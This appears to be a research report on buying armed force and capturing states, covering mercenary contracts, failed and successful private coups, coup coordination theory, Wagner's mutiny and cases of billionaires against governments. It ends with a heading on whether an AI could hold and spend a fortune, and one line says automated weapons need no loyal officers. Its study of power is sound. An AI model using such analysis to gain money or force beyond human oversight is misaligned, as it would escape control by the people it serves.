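Enforcement was poor at first. In 1854 a San Francisco jury took eight minutes to acquit William Walker, an American adventurer who had led a private invasion of Mexico. The next year he landed in Nicaragua with about sixty men at the invitation of one side in a civil war, and by 1856 he was the country's president. Neighbouring countries drove him out in 1857, with help from the shipping magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt, whose business he had damaged.

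States also stopped hiring mercenaries. According to *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies*, it became common sense in the nineteenth century that a country's army should be made up of its citizens. Some scholars explain this by the military success of citizen armies. Sarah Percy, in *Mercenaries* (2007), gives more weight to a moral objection to people who kill for money instead of a cause, which she traces back to the twelfth century. Her evidence makes it hard to call the objection modern, but rulers kept hiring mercenaries for centuries despite it. Governments probably acted on it only once they had another way to raise troops, much as they stopped selling public offices once they had another way to fill them.

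Private buyers lost access to armed force more slowly inside rich countries. In 1892 Henry Clay Frick, who ran Andrew Carnegie's steel business, sent 300 agents of the Pinkerton detective company to retake a mill in Homestead, Pennsylvania, from striking workers. About ten people died in a day of fighting, and the agents surrendered. Frick got the mill back because the state took his side. The governor sent some 8,500 state militiamen, who secured it for him.

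### Who buys armed force today

Private military companies sell armed protection, training or combat. Most offer guarding, logistics and training, and their largest customers have been governments. In March 2010 the US Defense Department had about 207,000 contractors and 175,000 troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, although most of the contractors cooked, drove or repaired things. Blackwater, the best-known American firm, earned about $1 billion from federal contracts between 2001 and 2006.

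Companies also buy protection for themselves. Executive Outcomes, a South African firm that the former army officer Eeben Barlow founded in 1989, worked for De Beers, Chevron, Rio Tinto Zinc and Texaco, according to The History Reader's *Blood Money*. Around 2010, when Somali pirates were seizing dozens of ships a year, shipowners hired small teams of armed guards. Pirates are not known to have hijacked a ship with such a team on board.

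This kind of force works well, but its scope is narrow. A guard on a tanker may shoot at pirates who try to board it, but he can't collect taxes from coastal villages. South Africa has more than 500,000 private guards, about three times its number of police officers. They work for thousands of firms, and each guard has authority over little more than a gate or a shopping centre.

### What a combat contract cost

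A few firms have openly sold combat. In the three best-documented contracts, the buyer was a government. The figures are approximate because published accounts differ.

| Contract | Price | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Outcomes, Angola, 1993 to 1996 | $40 million a year | 500 | Rebels lost ground and signed a peace agreement in 1994; war resumed in 1998 |
| Executive Outcomes, Sierra Leone, 1995 to 1997 | $35 million over 21 months | 150 to 350 | Rebels lost the diamond fields; soldiers overthrew the government four months after the firm left |
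| Sandline, Papua New Guinea, 1997 | $36 million | 70 | The national army arrested the contractors before they fought |

Executive Outcomes' work in Angola began with a private client, an oil company that wanted to recover equipment from Soyo, a town held by the rebel movement UNITA. Fewer than a hundred of the firm's men took Soyo with the help of Angolan soldiers, but UNITA recaptured it after they left. The government then hired the firm to train its army and fight alongside it. Angola's army was far larger than the firm's contingent and was buying new weapons at the time, so the rebels' retreat can't be attributed to the contractors alone.

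In Sierra Leone, Revolutionary United Front rebels were about twenty miles from the capital when Executive Outcomes arrived in 1995. The firm drove them back within weeks, using helicopters and working with soldiers and local hunters' militias.

But Executive Outcomes did not control the government it had saved. In January 1996 Sierra Leone's military ruler, Valentine Strasser, lost power to his deputy, and the firm did not intervene. A peace agreement later that year required the firm to leave, and it departed in January 1997, when the government still owed it about $19.5 million. A mining company with links to the firm had obtained a diamond concession, and the concession may have mattered more to the firm's backers than the fees.

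Papua New Guinea's prime minister, Julius Chan, wanted to end a long rebellion on the island of Bougainville, where fighting had closed one of the world's largest copper mines. In January 1997 his government agreed to pay Sandline, a British firm, $36 million, half of it in advance. Sandline hired most of its men from Executive Outcomes.

Jerry Singirok, the commander of the national army, had his soldiers detain the contractors in March and called on Chan to resign. His troops were badly paid and equipped, and many resented how much the foreigners would be paid. Crowds joined the protest, soldiers surrounded parliament, and Chan stepped aside within two weeks. He lost his seat in that year's election.

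Chan was the lawful head of Papua New Guinea's government and had already paid Sandline $18 million, but his own army was still able to stop the purchase. An international tribunal ruled that the contract bound the state, and Papua New Guinea settled with Sandline in 1999 for about $13 million. A state can hire soldiers under a contract that outside judges will enforce, which a private person planning a coup can't do.

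### Equatorial Guinea, 2004

In 2004, Equatorial Guinea, a small African dictatorship, produced roughly 350,000 barrels of oil a day, then worth more than $10 million. Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer who had co-founded Sandline, planned to replace President Teodoro Obiang with an exiled politician, Severo Moto. Prosecutors alleged that companies linked to the plotters would get oil rights in return.

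Private investors funded the 2004 coup attempt in Equatorial Guinea. Nobody has published a full account of the budget, but estimates run to a few million dollars. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, paid about $275,000 towards a helicopter. In 2005 he pleaded guilty in South Africa to helping finance the plot, though he said he had not known its purpose at first. He received a fine of about $500,000 and a suspended sentence.

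On 7 March 2004 police in Zimbabwe arrested Mann and about seventy other men when their plane stopped in Harare to collect weapons. Authorities in Equatorial Guinea arrested an advance party led by Nick du Toit, a former South African colonel. South African intelligence had learned of the plan and warned both governments. A court in Equatorial Guinea sentenced Mann and du Toit to about 34 years each, and Obiang pardoned them in 2009.

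The plotters' failure shows how hard it is to hide such a plan. To recruit the men, find investors and buy the weapons, they had to tell people who might talk, and a foreign government had good reason to listen. Their failure doesn't show whether seventy men could have taken the palace, because they never reached the country.

### Venezuela, 2020

In October 2019, representatives of Juan Guaidó, whom the United States and many other countries recognised as Venezuela's president, signed an agreement with Silvercorp, a small Florida security firm. Its owner, the former American soldier Jordan Goudreau, was to capture Nicolás Maduro, who governed the country. The agreed price was about $213 million. Private investors were to provide the initial money and be repaid from future oil sales.

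Goudreau received very little of the money. Guaidó's adviser J. J. Rendón said he had paid him $50,000 for expenses and that his side had then abandoned the plan. Goudreau continued with a few dozen Venezuelan deserters in Colombia, where police seized a shipment of their weapons. Maduro's government had informers in the group, and the Associated Press published an account of the plot two days before the operation began.

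About sixty men set out by boat on 3 May 2020, although the plan was for 300 to 800. Venezuelan forces killed at least six people and captured about ninety, including two Americans. Silvercorp later sued Rendón in Florida for $1.4 million it said he still owed.

The United States military captured Maduro in January 2026 in a raid involving more than 150 aircraft. Even then, his vice-president took over and most of his government stayed in office. The soldiers, judges and officials who had obeyed Maduro had someone else to obey, so removing him did not give his captors control of the state.

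In July 2021 hired gunmen, mostly Colombian former soldiers, killed Haiti's president, Jovenel Moïse, in his home. Haitian police caught most of them within days, and the people accused of organising the attack did not take power. Rodolphe Jaar, a businessman who had helped pay for it, is serving a life sentence in the United States.

### When a bought coup worked

A few private buyers have succeeded. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, a banana importer in New Orleans, helped Manuel Bonilla, the former president of Honduras, invade the country with a ship and a small band of mercenaries. Bonilla was president again by 1912 and granted Zemurray land and tax exemptions.

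In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard landed with about fifty men in the Comoros, an island country near Madagascar, and overthrew its government. Ahmed Abdallah, a wealthy merchant and former president living in exile, had helped pay for the operation, and he returned to office after the coup.

Abdallah then depended on Denard, the man he had hired. Denard had helped to depose him in 1975 and now ran his presidential guard. In 1989 Abdallah was shot dead in his palace while Denard was in the room. A French court later acquitted Denard of murder.

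Honduras and the Comoros were poor countries with weak armies, and in both cases the new ruler already had some supporters there, to whom the buyers added a small force. Private coups can sometimes work, despite the failures in Equatorial Guinea and Venezuela, but there is no case like Honduras or the Comoros in a large or rich state.

### Why soldiers wait to see who is winning

Most coups come from inside a country's own armed forces. According to Lawfare, 80 percent of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67 percent in Latin America had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh used records of 471 attempts worldwide and 300 hours of interviews with participants to find out why some succeed.

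War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* explains Singh's argument that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, and being on the losing side can mean prison or death, so an officer tries to join whichever side he expects other officers to join. Singh rejects both the view of a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, and the view of it as an election, in which soldiers back the side they prefer.

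Suppose a financier offers a colonel a reward if he joins a coup and it succeeds. If it fails, the colonel will go to prison, which he considers as bad as losing $9 million. He loses nothing by staying in barracks, whether or not the coup succeeds. He should join only if the expected reward is larger than the expected loss.

| Reward if the coup succeeds | Chance of success at which the colonel would join |
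|---|---|
| $1 million | above 90% |
| $3 million | above 75% |
| $9 million | above 50% |
| $81 million | above 10% |

A buyer can offer more money to a colonel who has little confidence in the plot, but the price rises steeply as his confidence falls. Paying in advance doesn't solve this, because the colonel could keep the money and stay in barracks, or report the plot and collect a reward from the government as well.

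The colonel's estimate of success depends on what he expects the other colonels to do. If they all knew that everyone else had accepted, each might join for a small bribe. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* identifies it as a basis of Singh's theory. A buyer could create common knowledge by announcing his offers, but that would also alert the government. He has to bribe officers separately and secretly, so none of them can be sure that the others have accepted.

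Singh found that successful coups were strongly correlated with the plotters' ability to appear already in control. Generals can do this more easily than outsiders because they have rank, troops and the authority to give orders. The correlation may exaggerate the effect, since plotters with more real support can also project control more easily. But a private buyer is at a disadvantage either way. He has no rank, and a force of seventy foreigners gives an ordinary soldier little reason to think the government has fallen. Automated weapons, unlike a colonel, would not have to decide which side to support.

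### Machiavelli and the Wagner Group

Niccolò Machiavelli called mercenaries "useless and dangerous" in *The Prince*, which he wrote around 1513. He argued that an unskilful hired captain will lose the war, and a skilful one can't be trusted because he wants power for himself. One of his examples was Sforza, who defeated Venice for Milan in 1448 and then allied with Venice against Milan. Another was Carmagnola, who had won battles for Venice but then seemed reluctant to fight. The Venetians were afraid either to keep him or to let him go, so they executed him.

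Machiavelli was not neutral about hired soldiers, since he had organised a citizen militia for Florence, which fled from Spanish troops at Prato in 1512. Some hired soldiers have been very loyal. Hundreds of Swiss guards died defending the French royal palace in 1792, though they belonged to a permanent regiment with a reputation to protect, unlike a company on a six-month contract.

The Wagner Group is the best modern test of his argument. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman who got rich on state catering contracts, financed and led it from 2014. It fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, and using it let the Russian government deny involvement. American estimates put its force in Ukraine at about 50,000 men by early 2023, most of them recruited from prisons.

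President Vladimir Putin said in June 2023 that the state had fully funded Wagner, which Prigozhin called a private company. Putin said this included about 86 billion roubles, or roughly $1 billion, in wages and bonuses over the previous year. The Defence Ministry also supplied Wagner's ammunition, and Prigozhin complained publicly when deliveries fell short.

In June 2023 Russia's defence ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Yevgeny Prigozhin's control of the group. On 23 June he began a mutiny. His men occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without much resistance, shot down several aircraft and sent a column to within about 200 kilometres of Moscow. He claimed to have 25,000 fighters.

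Few soldiers tried to stop Prigozhin, but no large unit joined him, which fits Singh's account of officers who wait to see what others will do. He turned back after a day in return for a promise that he would not face charges. Two months later, he died when his plane crashed. American officials believed that an explosion caused the crash, and the Kremlin denied any involvement.

The Defence Ministry then took over much of what he had built. Some fighters signed contracts with the regular forces, and a new organisation under the ministry, the Africa Corps, replaced Wagner in several countries. In June 2025 Wagner announced that it was leaving Mali, but the Africa Corps stayed.

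Prigozhin came closer to threatening a nuclear-armed state than any other businessman in recent times, and his men were loyal enough to march on their own capital. But he could not have paid and armed them for long without the government he was marching against. His own fortune came largely from state contracts, so the state could cut off both its funding for his men and his own income at once.

### Laws against private war

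Several kinds of law restrict the purchase of armed force.

| Law | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US Neutrality Act (1794) | Makes it a crime to prepare, pay for or join a military expedition from the United States against a country with which it is at peace | Prosecutions are rare, and the maximum prison term is three years |
| US state laws on private militias | Forbid unauthorised groups to act as military units | States seldom enforce them |
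| South Africa's Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act (1998) | Requires government approval to provide military help abroad | Many South Africans have worked abroad without approval |
| UN mercenary convention (1989, in force from 2001) | Bans recruiting, using, financing and training mercenaries | Fewer than forty states had joined by 2025, and none of the largest military powers |
| Montreux Document (2008) | Restates states' existing duties and lists good practices for hiring security firms | It is not binding |

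The Neutrality Act is the most relevant law for a rich American because it covers anyone who provides the money. Cherno Njie, a Texas property developer, paid for an attempt to overthrow the president of the Gambia in December 2014, with a budget of about $220,000. Guards at the presidential residence fought back and killed several of the attackers. Njie pleaded guilty under the Act and was sentenced to a year and a day. Mann and du Toit faced decades in prison in Equatorial Guinea, so the risk of punishment in the target country may deter a plotter more than American law does.

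South Africa's law had a clearer effect. Executive Outcomes closed at the end of 1998, soon after the law passed, and prosecutors later used the law against Thatcher. Parliament approved a stricter law in 2006, but the government had still not brought it into force by 2025.

The UN convention is hard to apply because a fighter must meet every condition of its main definition to count as a mercenary. Among other conditions, he must be fighting in an armed conflict chiefly for private gain, and must not be a citizen or resident of a country in the conflict or a member of its armed forces. A firm can avoid this definition by formally enrolling its men in the client's army. A second definition, which covers foreigners recruited to overthrow a government, better suits cases like Equatorial Guinea.

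Governments also ignore their own bans when it suits them. Recruiting mercenaries was a crime under Russian law throughout the years the state was paying Wagner. American courts convicted four Blackwater guards over a 2007 shooting in Baghdad that killed 17 civilians, according to Iraqi investigators. Donald Trump pardoned the guards in 2020.

Some enforcement became stricter in 2025 and 2026. Former Colombian soldiers have fought for pay in Haiti, Ukraine and Sudan, and in December 2025 Colombia's Congress approved the UN convention, a step towards joining it. The same month the United States imposed sanctions on a network that had recruited Colombians to fight for a Sudanese paramilitary force. American prosecutors charged Goudreau in 2024 with smuggling weapons for the Venezuelan plot, but by 2026 he had missed a court hearing and the FBI was looking for him.

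Governments continued to hire private firms over the same period. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Vectus Global, a company run by Blackwater's founder, Erik Prince, planned to send nearly 200 people to help Haiti's government fight criminal gangs. Under a ten-year agreement, the firm would also help collect taxes on goods crossing the border. The East India Company also combined soldiers with tax collection, but it had conquered Bengal first, whereas Prince's firm was invited by Haiti's government, which could withdraw the invitation.

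## When has a fortune captured a state, and when has the state taken the fortune?

State capture means that a private person or group gains lasting control over what a state's institutions decide. Bidzina Ivanishvili has come close to this in Georgia, and Vladimir Plahotniuc did so in Moldova for about three years. Neither needed to hire an army. But officials in Russia and China broke the power of much richer men within months. Who commands the police and whether the courts can restrain them explain these outcomes better than the size of a fortune does.

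### How many billionaires hold office

In *Billionaire Politicians* (2023), Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts traced the careers of 2,072 people on the Forbes list of billionaires. Of these, 242 (11.7 percent) had sought or held formal political office, and all but eight of the 242 had held it. Billionaires won 158 of the 198 direct elections in which they ran.

An 80 percent success rate doesn't show that money wins elections. Billionaires can pay for their own campaigns, and some own newspapers or television channels, but they can also wait for a race they are likely to win. Each re-election also counts separately, so a few long careers in safe seats could raise the rate.

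Billionaires are much more likely to enter politics in autocracies (about 29 percent) than in democracies (about 5 percent). China accounts for 116 of the 242 billionaires who have entered politics, while the United States, which has far more billionaires, accounts for 21. Without China, the share of billionaires worldwide who have entered politics falls to about 7 percent. Nearly all of the 116 sit in two national assemblies that do little more than approve what Communist Party leaders have already decided. Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that these billionaires want useful contacts and a way to show loyalty to the people who could ruin them. A seat may therefore be a sign that its holder needs protection.

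A legislative seat can still be very profitable. In *Businesspeople in Elected Office*, Szakonyi (2017) studied 2,703 Russian companies whose directors ran for regional legislatures between 2004 and 2013. He compared companies whose directors narrowly won with those whose directors narrowly lost, since luck often decides close races and the two groups should otherwise be similar. Winning raised a company's revenue by about 60 percent and its profitability by 15 percent over the director's term.

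The gains came mainly from officials giving these companies more state contracts, not from easier loans. The gains were much smaller when many businesspeople won seats in the same legislature, because these members were competing for the same favours. In *Renting Elected Office* (2016), the dissertation behind this article, Szakonyi argues that directors run for office when they can't trust politicians to keep their promises. A director who holds the seat himself doesn't have to rely on a bargain he can't enforce. But he gains only one vote in a regional assembly and some helpful contacts, which is not enough to control a state.

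### Bidzina Ivanishvili in Georgia

Ivanishvili made most of his money in Russia, in banking and metals. Forbes estimated his fortune at $6.4 billion in 2012, equal to about 40 percent of what Georgia produced in a year. A fortune that large relative to American output would have been more than $6 trillion.

When Ivanishvili announced in October 2011 that he would enter politics, President Mikheil Saakashvili's government cancelled his citizenship within days. A court later fined him about $90 million for breaking party funding rules, though an appeal court halved the fine. The government could do little more financial damage to him because most of his money was abroad.

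Ivanishvili's coalition, Georgian Dream, won the parliamentary election of October 2012 with about 55 percent of the vote. He had paid for much of its organisation, and his wife owned a television channel, TV9. Two weeks before the vote, TV9 and another station broadcast videos of guards torturing prisoners, which brought crowds onto the streets. Saakashvili accepted defeat. Ivanishvili won power through an election he could have lost, and the videos may have helped him as much as his money did.

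Ivanishvili became prime minister but resigned after about a year, and he has held no state office since. His successor, Irakli Garibashvili, had worked for his companies. Vakhtang Gomelauri, who had once headed Ivanishvili's bodyguards, later ran the state security service and then the interior ministry, which commands the police.

Georgia's prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, denies that Ivanishvili governs the country. But he said in June 2026 that Ivanishvili's position prevails "more often than not" when the ruling party's leaders discuss important questions, according to JAMnews' *Kobakhidze* (2026). He also said that Ivanishvili stays out of appointments. Yet *Иванишвили 70 лет* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Грузия, reports that Ivanishvili's post as the party's honorary chairman lets him openly take part in approving candidates for political jobs.

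His fortune has shrunk relative to Georgia's economy, but he has kept his power. Forbes Georgia valued the fortune at 7.25 billion lari in March 2026, about 7 percent of the economy by the figures in JAMnews' *Georgia's richest people* (2026). Bloomberg's higher estimate of $3.7 billion, reported in OC Media's *'A list of rich people in a poor country'*, would make it about 10 percent. A huge fortune probably helped him win power, but he didn't need one on the same scale to keep it, because his party now controlled the state's police and budget.

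Other rich Georgians seem careful. In the same OC Media article, Roman Gotsiridze, a former governor of the central bank, says only four of the country's hundred richest people are unafraid to advertise with media that criticise the government.

Foreign governments can still reach some of Ivanishvili's money. The United States sanctioned him in December 2024. The Messenger's *Ivanishvili-Linked Companies Shift Ownership From Luxembourg to His Wife* (2026) reports that at least eight companies linked to him moved from a Luxembourg owner to his wife in August 2026, and that a critic interpreted the move as protection against possible British sanctions. Kobakhidze says the sanctions have caused Ivanishvili difficulties without changing his politics.

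Badri Patarkatsishvili, an even richer Georgian, had already failed. He had an estimated $12 billion when he died in February 2008, nearly equal to Georgia's annual output at the time, and he owned the popular television channel Imedi. He supported protests against Saakashvili in November 2007. Riot police stormed the channel and took it off the air, and prosecutors accused him of plotting a coup. He ran for president from abroad in January 2008 and won about 7 percent of the vote.

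### Vladimir Plahotniuc in Moldova

Plahotniuc owned several of Moldova's largest television channels and led its Democratic Party from 2016 to 2019. The party had won only 19 of the 101 seats in parliament in 2014, but it gained a majority as members of other parties changed sides. His opponents said he bribed and threatened these members, which he denied. In January 2016 the president refused to nominate him as prime minister, so an ally, Pavel Filip, took the job.

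Plahotniuc had great influence over the police and courts in these years, according to ERR's *Moldova kohus mõistis miljardikelmuses süüdistatud oligarhi 19 aastaks vangi*. The US government later accused him of using law enforcement against political and business rivals, as WTOP News' *A Moldovan oligarch and ex-opposition leader gets a 19-year sentence* (2026) reports. Nobody has a reliable estimate of his fortune, and some of it may have been a result of his power rather than the source of it.

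Plahotniuc lost control within a week in June 2019. An election in February had left no party with a majority, and his pro-Russian and pro-European opponents unexpectedly formed a coalition. The Constitutional Court ruled that they had missed a deadline, suspended the president and gave his powers to Filip, who called a new election. For several days Moldova had two governments. Russia and the European Union, which seldom agreed about Moldova, both supported the new coalition. On 14 June Filip's cabinet resigned and Plahotniuc left the country. The court reversed its rulings the next day.

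The speed of the judges' reversal suggests that they had supported Plahotniuc because they expected him to stay in power. Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup try to join the side they think others will join, and the same may be true of judges.

Greece arrested Plahotniuc in July 2025 and sent him back to Moldova that September. In April 2026 a court sentenced him to 19 years in prison over the theft of about $1 billion from three banks in 2014, roughly 12 percent of the country's annual output, according to RFE/RL's *Moldovan Oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc Sentenced To 19 Years In Prison*. The court also ordered him to pay about $58 million and €5.2 million, as Ziarul de Gardă's *Vladimir Plahotniuc, CONDAMNAT la 19 ani de închisoare în dosarul „Frauda bancară* (2026) reports. He denies the charges and has appealed. Prosecutors have also appealed, asking for 25 years and further confiscations,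 according to Timpul's *Dosarul „Frauda bancară* (2026).

Plahotniuc calls the verdict political revenge, but Iulian Groza, who leads a Moldovan think tank, sees it as proof that a reform requiring judges to pass integrity checks has worked. In November 2026 the European Union's highest court upheld a ruling that cancelled the EU's 2023 sanctions on Plahotniuc, according to The Insider's *EU loses court battle over sanctions against convicted Moldovan oligarch Vladimir Plahotniuc* (2026). The EU's governments had relied on Moldovan investigations without checking whether those proceedings respected his rights. A newer decision keeps him on the sanctions list, so his assets remain frozen.

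### Silvio Berlusconi in Italy

Berlusconi owned Italy's three largest private television channels when he entered politics in January 1994. He founded a party, Forza Italia, with help from managers in his advertising company, and became prime minister after an election two months later. He held the post for about nine years in total between 1994 and 2011. His fortune was never much more than 1 percent of Italy's annual output, so he could not have had as much weight in the national economy as Ivanishvili did.

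Silvio Berlusconi's television channels had helped him long before he ran. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), compared Italian towns that received his channels before 1985 with similar towns that received them later, often because hills blocked the signal. Towns with early reception gave his party about one percentage point more of the vote, and the difference lasted for five elections. The channels showed hardly any news then, so political messages can't have caused the difference. Durante and colleagues think years of light entertainment made viewers more open to his simple, populist style.

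Holding office also helped his business. Stefano DellaVigna and three colleagues found in *Market-Based Lobbying* (2016) that companies, especially those in heavily regulated industries, moved advertising to his channels when he was prime minister. They estimated that this brought his television group about €1 billion in extra profit. In 2004 his majority in parliament passed a law that let him keep all three channels, despite Constitutional Court rulings that would have taken one of them off ordinary television.

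But Berlusconi never controlled the state as a whole. His first government fell in December 1994, after less than a year, and he lost the 1996 election. He returned to power in 2001 but lost the 2006 election. The Constitutional Court twice struck down laws that protected him from prosecution while he was prime minister. In July 2011, when he was back in office, a court ordered his holding company to pay €560 million to a rival because a bribed judge had helped it win control of a publisher. He resigned that November, when investors were losing confidence in Italy's debt, and two years later the Senate expelled him after a conviction for tax fraud. He kept most of his fortune until he died in 2023.

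### How Russia took Yukos

Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest person in Russia in 2003, with a fortune Forbes put at about $15 billion. He ran the oil company Yukos, which he had bought cheaply from the state in the 1990s. He gave money to several opposition parties and, at a televised meeting, confronted President Vladimir Putin about corruption. The government then dismantled his company in six steps.

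1. In October 2003 armed officers arrested Khodorkovsky on his plane in Siberia, and a court kept him in custody.
2. Within days, prosecutors froze the block of shares through which he and his partners controlled Yukos, so they could not sell it.
3. Tax officials reopened the company's accounts for 2000 and later years. They said it had used sham companies in low-tax regions, and their claims eventually came to more than $20 billion.
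4. Courts froze the company's assets, which made it hard to raise the money to pay.
5. In December 2004 the government auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, which produced about 60 percent of the company's oil. An unknown firm bought it for $9.35 billion, although a bank working for the government had valued it at $14.7 billion or more. The state oil company Rosneft bought the firm a few days later.
6. A court declared Yukos bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft bought most of what was left.

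Each step resembled ordinary law enforcement. Yukos had used aggressive schemes to avoid tax, as other oil companies had. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that Russia had enforced the tax bills too quickly and harshly, but it did not find proof of a political motive. In 2014, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and awarded former shareholders about $50 billion. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025, but Russia still refuses to pay.

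Krcmaric and colleagues note that Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison and came out with a tiny fraction of his wealth. They think other billionaires learned from his fate to show their loyalty.

Large fortunes are easy to seize because they consist mostly of legal claims. A share is an entry in a register, and the people who keep the register obey court orders. A bank deposit is a claim on the bank, which officials can forbid the bank to pay. Officials can also cancel a licence to drill for oil or run a television channel, and a company that depends on state contracts can lose its income when they expire. Physical assets such as gold don't depend on a register, but the police can still arrest their owner.

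Officials can also do great damage without confiscating anything. Suppose an owner has $10 billion in shares and has borrowed $2 billion against them. An investigation halves the share price, and the lenders demand repayment. He could repay them by selling two-fifths of his shares, but if a court has frozen them, he will default.

### Jack Ma's missing share sale

Chinese officials subdued Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, without arresting him. In late 2020 he was worth about $60 billion and controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that was about to raise more than $34 billion in the largest share sale in history. In a speech on 24 October he criticised China's financial regulators and said its banks behaved like pawnshops. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the sale.

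Regulators then ordered Ant to reorganise under stricter rules and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. Ma largely disappeared from public view. In January 2023 Ant announced that his share of its votes would fall from more than 50 percent to about 6 percent. His fortune had roughly halved since the speech, mostly because Alibaba's shares had fallen.

The regulators also had ordinary reasons to act. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but left banks to carry nearly all the risk, and regulators were already preparing new rules on such lending. The speech may have affected the timing more than the policy. Ma is still a billionaire, and Xi Jinping, China's leader, included him in a meeting with business leaders in February 2025. Officials took away his control of Ant but let him keep most of what he owned, which shows that a government can end a rich man's power without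 taking his fortune.

### Why the rich gave up their weapons

In *Oligarchy*, the political scientist Jeffrey Winters (2011) argues that wealth gives its owners power but also exposes them to threats, so their basic political aim is to defend their wealth. The threats can come from the poor, other rich people or a ruler. Rich people once defended their wealth with castles and private armies. In a later essay, Winters explains that the modern state offered to protect their property by law if they disarmed, which saved them the cost of defending it themselves.

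This bargain leaves the rich dependent on whoever commands the state's force. Winters (2012) distinguishes regimes partly by how they protect property. In a sultanistic oligarchy, one powerful ruler protects the property of wealthy people who can't defend it themselves. In a civil oligarchy, impersonal laws protect property, and the ruler has to obey them too. Khodorkovsky depended on a ruler's goodwill, but Berlusconi could rely on the law even when his opponents governed.

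Wealth defence fits the Russian directors who ran for office and the Californian billionaires who fought a wealth tax in 2026. It explains Ivanishvili less well, because his fortune was safer before he challenged Saakashvili. Winters could reply that power protects Ivanishvili's wealth in the long run. But the theory is hard to test if almost anything a rich person does in politics can count as defending wealth.

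### Elon Musk in Washington

Musk spent heavily on the 2024 US elections and then had a large role in the government in early 2025. He was the public face of the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which President Trump created on his first day back in office. Its staff gained access to many agencies' computer systems, pushed those agencies to dismiss tens of thousands of employees and helped to close the foreign aid agency, USAID.

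None of this power belonged to Musk. He was an unpaid adviser, classed as a temporary employee who may work only 130 days a year. The White House told a court in February 2025 that he had no authority to make government decisions himself. In March, after cabinet members complained, Trump told them that they were in charge of staffing their own departments and that Musk could only advise.

Musk left at the end of May and soon attacked Trump's main tax and spending bill. On 5 June Trump suggested that the government could save money by ending its contracts and subsidies for Musk's companies. Tesla's shares fell 14 percent that day. A month later Congress passed the bill, which ended the tax credit for electric car buyers early. Musk announced that he would found a new party but never did.

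The government depended on Musk as well. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts after the quarrel and found most of them too important to the military and NASA to cancel. That dependence may have been Musk's best protection, because courts work slowly and a government doesn't need a legal reason to choose another supplier for the next contract.

Trump and Musk appeared together in public again in September 2025, and Musk attended a dinner at the White House in November. In 2026 he was again the Republicans' largest donor. Both men had reasons to make peace, since Trump's party wanted money and Musk wanted contracts and friendly regulators. But Musk did not regain his power over the agencies, which only Trump could give him.

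Other American companies have had to consider the president's goodwill. In 2025 the media company Paramount agreed to pay $16 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump that Washington Monthly calls meritless, and federal regulators then approved its merger with Skydance. They might have approved it without the settlement. Krcmaric and colleagues wrote in 2023 that billionaires in democracies routinely criticise politicians without suffering for it, but fewer American billionaires might agree today.

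### What separates the outcomes

In Thailand, Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications billionaire, founded a party and won two national elections by wide margins, but the army overthrew him in 2006. Courts later confiscated about $1.4 billion of his family's money. The table compares all eight men. Its wealth figures are rough, and the judgments about courts are this report's own.

| Person | Wealth as a share of yearly output | Major media | Own party | Command of police and army | Courts able to resist the government | Result |
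|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanishvili, since 2012 | 40%, later 7–10% | Small channel | Yes | Allies | Weak | Still dominant |
| Plahotniuc, 2016–2019 | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Allies, until 2019 | Weak | Fled, later convicted |
| Berlusconi, 1994–2011 | About 1% | Yes | Yes | Only through his office | Strong | Lost office, kept his fortune |
| Thaksin, 2001–2006 | About 1% | One channel | Yes | Not the army | Weak | Lost office and $1.4 billion |
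| Patarkatsishvili, 2007–2008 | Nearly 100% | Yes | No | Opponents | Weak | Lost his channel |
| Khodorkovsky, 2003 | About 3% | Little | No | Opponents | Weak | Lost his company and freedom |
| Ma, 2020 | 0.4% | Some | No | Communist Party | Weak | Lost control of Ant |
| Musk, 2025 | About 1% | Yes (X) | No | The president | Strong | Lost his role, kept his fortune |

Having a political party seems to matter more than the relative size of a fortune or media ownership. All four men who led a government or controlled one from outside had their own party, which could win elections and supply loyal people for public jobs, though a party did not protect Thaksin from the army. Relative size does not explain who succeeded, since Patarkatsishvili had the largest fortune by that measure and failed. Media ownership doesn't either, because a government with obedient police can shut down a television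 channel.

The men who lost most faced a government or army willing to use force against them, in a country where the courts did not stop it. Independent courts seem to make it less likely that a rich person will capture the state or that the state will take their fortune. They kept Berlusconi from putting himself above the law and made it harder for his opponents to take his property. Where courts are weak, a rich person has more to gain from capturing the state and more to lose if somebody else controls it.

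Eight cases can't prove this. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations don't appear in the table. These cases are also famous because they ended dramatically. Rich people who quietly get what they want from a government, or who give in before it threatens them, seldom make the news. And commanding the police is partly what it means to have captured a state, so it is unsurprising that the two go together.

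A fairer test would start with every billionaire who openly opposed a government, including those the government left alone, and record who controlled the police and courts beforehand. The data from Krcmaric and colleagues would be a good starting point, but they cover only the formal offices that billionaires sought or held. They would therefore leave out Khodorkovsky's donations to opposition parties, Ma's speech and most of the years in which Ivanishvili has dominated Georgia.

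## Could an AI system hold and spend a fortune of its own?

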